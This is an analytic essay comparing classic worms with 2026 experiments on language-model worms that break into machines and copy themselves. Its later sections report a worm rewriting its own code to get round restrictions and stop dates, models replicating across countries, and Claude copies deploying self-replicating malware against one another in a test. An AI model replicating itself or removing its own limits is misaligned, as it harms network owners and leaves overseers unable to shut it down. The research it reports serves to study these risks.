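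### The three worms compared

The first five rows of this table apply the definition to each worm, and the last four show who or what did the operator's four tasks.

| | Morris worm | Conficker | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an environment | Unix computers and their network | Windows computers and the internet | Windows computers and industrial controllers |
| Senses it | Reads lists of other computers and listens for other copies | Checks the date and, in variant C, the versions of other copies' programs | Checks the controller, the motor drives and their speed |
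| Acts on it over time | Attacks other computers in an endless loop | Keeps looking for new programs | Repeats its attacks about every four weeks |
| Pursues an agenda | Spreading | Spreading and running its operators' programs | Sabotaging one kind of equipment |
| Affects what it senses later | Its copies answer when new copies check for them | Sharing a program changes what it finds on other copies | Version 0.5 closes valves, then reads the pressure |
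| Choosing targets | The program | The program | The operators chose the plant, and the program identified the controllers |
| Timing the payload | No payload | Mostly the operators | The program |
| Updating the program | Nobody | The operators | The operators, when they could reach a copy |
| Stopping it | Nobody | Nobody, except that variant E deleted itself on a set date | The program stopped spreading after a set date |

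All three worms pass the test of affecting what they later sense. Version 0.5 of Stuxnet is the clearest case, because it closed valves, measured the rising pressure and used the result to decide when to move to the next stage. The Morris worm also affected what it could sense, but not in a way its author wanted. Its copies overloaded machines so badly that the copies could no longer connect to one another, and some then ran indefinitely.

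Slammer spread around the world without an operator, but it was probably not an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense. Its copies sent packets without waiting for replies, so a copy could not sense whether it had infected another machine.

Stuxnet had the most detailed plan of the three. It carried a description of the equipment to attack, the conditions for starting and the length of each attack. Conficker depended most on outside orders, since most of what it did besides spread came from programs its operators sent. After the defenders blocked the domain names that variants A and B used, these variants received no new programs but went on infecting machines. They were still agents under the definition, because spreading alone counts as an agenda. The Morris worm needed no orders, but it did little except spread.

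The definition also leaves open whether the agent is each copy or the whole worm. Franklin and Graesser allow for agents made up of smaller agents, and call such a system "fully connected" if every part communicates with every other. In the worms at Xerox PARC, every segment reported to every other and together they kept the worm at a set size, so it makes sense to treat each worm as a single agent. The Morris worm is better described as thousands of separate agents, because its copies checked only for others on the same machine and had no information about how far the worm had spread.

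### Choices made in advance

Somebody could accept everything in the table and still deny that the worms were agents, because their programmers had written all the rules. Tim McFarland, who studies the law on autonomous weapons, explains this objection in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a collection of legal studies from NATO's cyber defence centre. He imagines a program that searches a network for databases matching a description it carries, and damages any it finds. The developers selected the targets when they wrote the description, even though the program appears to select them. Stuxnet carried a similar instruction, which required at least 33 motor drives from particular makers.

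Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, a software agent's own agenda can consist of goals "designed in by some other agent", so the worms' goals can count as their own even though Morris and the operators of Stuxnet supplied them. People who don't accept the definition might reply that an agenda somebody else wrote is not the program's own in any interesting sense.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes a stricter standard from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on what its designer knew instead of what it perceives and learns. Stuxnet's operators wrote a great deal about Natanz into the program so that it could work without them, which left it little to learn. The detailed plan that makes Stuxnet look very autonomous in the sense of not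 needing orders therefore makes it look hardly autonomous by Russell and Norvig's standard.

The reply to the objection is that a rule written in advance does not determine what will happen in a situation its author has never seen. Morris wrote a rule for reading addresses from files on each infected computer, but he had not read most of those files. Where the worm went next depended on both the rule and the files. McFarland writes that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact steps it will take. He therefore calls such programs autonomous even though he agrees that developers make the choices. He sees autonomy as a form of control that people exercise "in advance rather than in real time".

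This reply also covers very simple devices such as land mines, which explode under people their makers never saw. McFarland notes that some writers attribute a degree of autonomy to mines. He does not try to draw a line between automated and autonomous systems, because he thinks the difference is one of degree. That seems right for worms, whose rules differed greatly in how much they left undecided.

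Both sides agree that the worm's author chose the rule and the program applied it to machines the author had not examined. They disagree about whether choosing the rule or applying it counts as choosing a target. The author's choice matters more for blame, as it did when the court convicted Morris for entering computers he had never selected individually. Chan and colleagues, like McFarland, also hold people responsible for what their programs do.

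Knowing what a worm's author chose is not enough to predict what the worm will do. Morris wrote the one-in-seven rule himself but misjudged its effect because he did not know how often copies would arrive. His mistake is not evidence that the worm had aims of its own, since an ordinary program can also surprise the person who wrote it. Chan and colleagues separate agency from bugs and other errors.

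### Spafford on artificial life

In the early 1990s some scientists asked whether computer viruses were a form of artificial life. Spafford tested viruses against nine properties of living things that J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin had proposed. He wrote that many of his comments might also apply to worms.

Viruses fit several of the nine properties of life. They store a description of themselves, interact with their environment, and keep working through disk errors and on many different machines. They also grow in number, and reports at the time suggested that infected systems were roughly doubling every year. Spafford thought viruses nearly matched another property, that life is a pattern rather than a particular object, although it was debatable whether a pattern inside a computer exists in space.

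Spafford had more doubts about two other properties. The parts of a computer virus depend on one another, as those of an organism do, but somebody can take a virus apart, reassemble it later and run it again. A virus also reproduces, but the computer makes the copies. He compared the code to blueprints for a copying machine. Somebody could build the machine and use it to copy the blueprints, but the blueprints would not have reproduced themselves. By his own account, though, biological viruses also depend on the cells they infect to make their copies, so the comparison may imply that they don't reproduce themselves either.

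Viruses did not meet the criteria for metabolism and evolution. A computer uses the same amount of energy whether it is running a virus or a game, so the virus does not convert energy itself. Some viruses change their code each time they copy themselves, but the code still does the same thing, and programmers write the rules for the changes. Two strains of a Macintosh virus could combine into a new form, but that form usually could not reproduce.

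Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive and could not become alive without a drastic change to the definition of life. He also feared that calling them alive would encourage careless people to write more of them. That is a good reason to use the term carefully, but it doesn't affect whether viruses are alive.

His point about evolution holds for Conficker, whose operators wrote every new variant. It holds less clearly for WannaCry. People made the altered versions, but the most common one seems to have outlasted the others without anyone planning it, which resembles natural selection.

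A worm does not need to be alive to be an agent, since even a thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition. But Spafford's main reason for denying that viruses evolve is that programmers make every change to them. This is close to the objection that worms only follow their programmers' choices.

### Four dimensions of agency

Chan and colleagues described four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than dividing systems into agents and non-agents. Two years later, *The AI Agent Index* (2025) used the same four to explain the new risks of AI agents.

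Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a review of the research on a subject. With a search engine, the user has to enter queries, choose papers, read them and write the summary. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the subject.

The paper is mainly about machine learning and does not rate any worms, so the ratings below are a rough application of its definitions. Several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

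| Characteristic | Morris worm | Conficker | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: reaching a goal without instructions on how to do it | Low | Low | Low |
| Directness of impact: affecting the world without a person in between | High | High for spreading, lower for its payload | High once it reached a controller |
| Goal-directedness: acting as if designed for a particular measurable objective | Medium | Medium | High |
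| Long-term planning: making decisions that depend on one another over time | Low | Low | Medium |

All three worms rate low on underspecification. Their authors specified how the worms would enter a machine and what they would do there, though not every machine they would enter. Morris's program, for example, could guess a password he did not know, but only from sources and rules he had given it.

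The worms differ more in directness of impact. The Morris worm entered and overloaded computers without anyone's help. Conficker could also spread by itself, but it could not install the spam program until somebody sent it. People had to carry Stuxnet across the air gap, but it then attacked the motors without further orders.

Stuxnet rates highest on goal-directedness because its checks and waiting periods all served one act of sabotage. Even so, its speed attack ran for a fixed time, whether or not the motors reached the target speed. Its rating for planning is also debatable. The program alternated between two attacks, so its actions depended on what it had done before. But it followed its operators' plan and could not make a new one if that plan failed.

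Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they associate mainly with directness of impact. They say many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. The worms were not confined in this way. Even Stuxnet, which had the narrowest target, infected about 100,000 computers.

### Was Stuxnet an autonomous weapon?

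The US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. DefenceTalk's *Pentagon* (2012) reports that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human involvement.

Whether Stuxnet meets this definition depends on whether its target was Natanz, which the operators had selected before releasing the worm, or the individual controllers, which the worm selected by checking the equipment connected to each one. Version 0.5 also scored the cascades and picked six. The worm then attacked without an operator's approval.

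Paul Scharre, who had a leading role in Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, defined an autonomous weapon more narrowly in a conversation for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons*, as one that "makes its own decisions about who to kill". Taken literally, this would exclude Stuxnet, which attacked machines. But he was simplifying for a general audience, and the 2012 directive also covered non-lethal force.

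Liivoja and Väljataga write that Stuxnet was "arguably" the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on how one defines a weapon. They count a system as autonomous in any task it can perform without a human operator's involvement at the time. By this standard, Stuxnet was autonomous when it attacked the centrifuges but not when it entered the plant, because it needed human help to get in. They also cite Jason Healey, who made a similar claim in 2013 on the grounds that an algorithm, instead of a person, had pulled the trigger.

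McFarland gives more weight to the people who prepared the attack. He cites Symantec's reconstruction, in which five to ten core developers may have needed six months to build the worm, and the operators also had to obtain two digital certificates that made its files look legitimate. He therefore objects to describing autonomous systems as independent of human control. This does not contradict Healey, because people can plan an attack in detail and still let a program start it.

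International discussions have mostly avoided the question. Liivoja and Väljataga found that the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons had avoided discussing autonomous cyber weapons. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, acknowledges that worms can operate autonomously in its definition of them, but does not examine what follows from that.

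The American directive excludes such programs. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "cyberspace capabilities", as well as mines. Both versions refer to autonomous systems in cyberspace, so excluding them does not imply that a worm cannot be autonomous.

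Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) took the first exclusion to mean that the Pentagon was permitting less human control over systems that deploy malware. That goes further than the directive's text, which neither permits nor forbids the use of weapons it does not cover. Other rules may still apply to them. Liivoja and Väljataga, citing Scharre's book *Army of None*, say that the drafters left cyber systems out because they were short of time and did not want to complicate a difficult subject further.

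The exclusion did not affect Stuxnet, which had stopped spreading five months before the first directive appeared. If the directive covered autonomous worms, the 2023 rules for other weapons would require a worm to complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intend, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators would also need clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Stuxnet's target check and stop date would have partly met the first requirement. Its operators could not have met the second for a copy behind the air gap, because they had no dependable way to send it an order.

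## What could these worms not work out for themselves, and can language models do it?

Stuxnet could attack Natanz on its own because its operators had studied the plant and written its instructions in advance. In 2026 researchers tested language-model worms, which do much of this work once they reach a machine. These worms use a large language model, a program that can write prose and code after training on huge amounts of text, to decide how to enter and use each machine.

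### The limits of fixed rules

Slammer exploited a single flaw, so it could not infect a machine that had Microsoft's patch. Other worms carried several exploits, but their programmers chose them all before release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that patching this fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread. Conficker was an exception because it could also guess passwords, and it was still on nearly a million machines after six years.

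A worm with fixed rules also copies its own faults. The altered version of WannaCry that could not encrypt anything was still spreading a year and a half after its release, and no copy could find and repair the damaged part.

These worms also could not make a plan for a system their authors had not foreseen. Version 0.5 of Stuxnet would have lost its target once Iran rearranged the cascades at Natanz. Mirai, a botnet that took over home routers and internet cameras in 2016, ran on many kinds of device only because people had prepared it for each kind. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, explains in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that every new type of processor required human work.

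The worms could gain new abilities only from an operator. Conficker's variant A kept exploiting the one flaw it started with. As far as the SRI team knew, it never received the March 2009 upgrade.

### A worm that plans each attack

Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built a language-model worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran Linux or Windows and stood in for a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers planted at least one vulnerability in each. The worm started with no information about the machines or their flaws.

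It used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training, and run the model without going through its developer.

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The paper gives 23.1 machines as 73.8 per cent of the network, but the correct figure is 70 per cent. The higher figure seems to be the share of the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

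Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the right flaw and a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out, often in its code. The worm spread anyway because other copies tried again. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance, at least one of three would succeed 82 per cent of the time, and at least one of five 94 per cent. But in a week the worm took only 70 per cent of the machines, which suggests that some were much harder for it than others and that repeated attempts helped less on those.

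The planted vulnerabilities included known software flaws and more general mistakes, such as default passwords and badly configured services. The worm did about equally well against both, with success rates of 52 and 55 per cent when each machine counts equally. A software patch does not remove a default password, and patching one flaw closes only one of the routes such a worm might try. Earlier worms also guessed passwords, but they could exploit only the kinds of mistake their programmers had thought of.

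Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts by using published information about the flaws, so its operator did not have to send it a new exploit. But the network had no real internet connection, so the researchers made that information available, and for two of the flaws it included instructions for exploiting them. The result shows that a worm can use a newly published exploit, which is easier than discovering a flaw nobody has described.

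Even so, Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm could act within days of a disclosure, before many organisations install the patch. The Witty worm appeared about a day after the flaw it exploited became public, but a person had written it for that flaw alone. A language-model worm with access to reports of new flaws could write attacks for one after another.

The worm could only partly deal with its own faults. The model could respond when an installation failed, for instance because a machine lacked necessary software. But it made so many errors in copying the worm that the researchers wrote conventional tools, which follow fixed rules, to do most of that job. With these tools, copying succeeded on 88 per cent of the machines the worm controlled.

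The network was also easier to attack than a real company's, because every machine was vulnerable and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many protected ones, or keep going while defenders were looking for it.

In the main runs, the language model ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, not on the victims' machines. They tested separately whether the worm could install the model on a machine with its own GPU, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers write in the abstract that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical". Each test supports part of that claim, but neither was a week-long outbreak that ran only on captured computing power.

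### Limits that a program can rewrite

On several occasions the worm altered its own code to get round a restriction, although nobody had instructed it to change itself.

Any limit that an operator builds into a worm is also code, so a worm that can rewrite itself may remove it. People removed the check that made WannaCry quit, which the worm could not have done itself. A language model repairing a failed installation may treat a worm's stop date as a fault and remove it, even without any goal of surviving. An operator who wants a worm to fix its own faults may therefore be unable to rely on its limits.

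Guan and colleagues therefore put their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. They also stopped treating the worm's logs as proof of what it had done, and inspected each machine directly. Someone who released a worm on the internet would have no such containment.

The worm in the Toronto experiment changed the code around its language model without changing the model's weights. This suggests that a botnet of language models could change its own behaviour, as some older malware does, without retraining the models. Bailey, however, told Engadget that retraining would be necessary.

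### Copying the model as well

A month before the Toronto paper appeared, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether a model could break into a machine and install a complete language model there. They worked at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California. Each run had an attacking machine and a target running a website with one vulnerability. The model had to break into the target, get login details, copy over the weights and supporting software, and start the new copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

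The published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column below includes them.

| Model | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
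| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |

Refusals are relevant to how these models would behave when somebody asks them to build a worm, but they are less useful as protection, at least for open-weight models. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works."

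The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy theirs, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how often it installed another company's model.

The larger Qwen model had more trouble copying itself than breaking in. In the runs in which it did not refuse, it gained full control of the target 64 per cent of the time but produced a working copy only 19 per cent of the time. Slammer did not have this problem because the whole worm fitted into one packet.

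Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves in turn. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy reached one in Finland, and the next reached one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and each used a different flaw. The researchers then ended the experiment.

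This chain shows that such a sequence is possible, but not how often it would succeed. In separate tests, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. Copies that kept trying would succeed much more often, as they did in the Toronto experiment.

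The set-up helped the models a great deal. The researchers told them to break in and replicate, gave each website a single easy flaw and no defences, and arranged in advance which machine each copy would attack next. In the chain across four countries, every machine also had a GPU powerful enough to run the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the work valuable but expected far weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

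In the same article, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warns that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. His team's experiment supports part of that warning, because each finished copy could run without the machine it came from. But the researchers did not test whether defenders could find and remove the copies.

They also measured only whether a model could replicate when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has some evidence on the second question. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which three copies of one Claude model had to convert a shared program into different programming languages. The copies used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic had designed the conflict to resemble behaviour it had already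 seen in real use, but a test built around a conflict cannot show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

### Fifteen television boxes

Both experiments relied on expensive GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could spread through cheap household devices instead. They work on the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

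In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters (weights) managed to set up the software for running a language model on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, the model's success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation of copies left notes for the next, without an update from any operator.

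Zhou and Freeman then ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, on 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so they split it across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes.

A further test, described most fully in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, covered the full cycle of replication on eight simulated Android devices. The model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, though Anthropic had left each device with an entry point that required no password. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. No other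 open-weight model in the test completed the cycle without GLM-5.2's help.

As Tom's Hardware points out, none of this shows that a small model can replicate by itself across household devices. The model that did the work was not the model that spread, so GLM-5.2 does not qualify as a worm, although the Qwen models in Palisade's chain do. Bailey made a similar objection, that a real botnet of this kind would more likely put a small program on each device and have it take instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm already worked this way on machines without a GPU.

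### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They wrote that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, these models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon after.

Some reports overstated this forecast. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, said that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The forecast was that they would reach the level of ability GLM-5.2 had shown in a simplified test, which left out the hardest part of breaking into a device.

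Anthropic acknowledged this gap. Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success, because they had made the break-in trivial, in a passage translated into French in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). They add that the smallest model able to replicate is still too large for the devices. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as saying "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

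Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, did not consider running a small model on cheap televisions a security crisis. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He was right that there was no immediate crisis, and Anthropic acknowledged this in its caveats. But the forecast depends on how fast small models improve, which his objection does not address.

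Palisade's results give some support to the forecast. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 4 of 31. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent between models released nine months apart. But the task was easy, so these improvements do not show how soon a small model could break into well-protected devices.

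Canal broadly accepted the forecast but would have expected the danger in the summer of 2027, and said Anthropic's staff might have better information than he did. Engadget also asked whether the warning was marketing, since Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing soon afterwards. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies were worried about one another's recklessness. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that the likelihood of models spreading by themselves was unknown but not zero.

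The study offers much less support for a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a month earlier. He suggested that within a year or sooner AI could hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet. A network of two million television boxes could hold about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with each copy needing 15 boxes. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that the network's combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, which are Nvidia GPUs made for data centres. Zhou and Freeman suggested that such a network might then break into data centres to get more computing power, but this would be harder than any task they tested.

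### What a language-model worm gives up

On a 100-megabit connection, Slammer sent about 28,000 copies of itself a second. A language-model worm that carried 100 gigabytes would need more than two hours to send one copy over the same connection. Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would also produce a lot of suspicious traffic (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

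A worm can avoid sending the weights from one victim to the next. In some of Palisade's runs, the model downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without any suggestion from the researchers. Each new machine still has to receive the whole file, and defenders can look for downloads from a known site. The Toronto worm could also put a copy without a language model on a small device and have it send its questions to an infected machine with a GPU. Such copies stop planning new attacks if they lose contact with every machine that runs the model.

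Cheap devices are slow even after the files arrive. Setting up the software took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model in Anthropic's study and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one, according to Centrum.cz. If the larger model's set-up time were the only delay, the roughly 17 doublings needed to grow from one copy to 133,000 would take 7 to 15 weeks. Slammer infected most of its victims within minutes. Even with fast GPUs, the Toronto worm added only about three machines a day on average, and at first the number of infected machines grew steadily instead of doubling.

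Defenders have a better chance against a worm that spreads slowly. When internet providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified the customers. With quarantine, the number of infections therefore halved about every four days. A worm that took longer than that to double would shrink if every provider cleaned up its customers' devices equally quickly. That would be hard to achieve, and providers would first have to recognise the infection. National campaigns against Conficker had no measurable benefit.

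Programs with fixed rules still spread widely. Kimwolf, a recent botnet that Engadget describes as hard-coded, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes of the kind Anthropic tested. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, a registry from which programmers download shared code. It stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which passed the worm to other developers. It could use the same plan for each victim because every developer published packages in the same way.

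An operator has little reason to put a language model in a worm when millions of devices share one weakness. The model is more useful where machines differ or their owners have patched the well-known flaws. Bailey expects AI to change who does the work of building botnets, and how much it costs, more than what botnets can do. Much of that work comes before release, when an operator adapts the program to each kind of device. If a language model did this adapting, the released worm could be as small and fast as the older ones.
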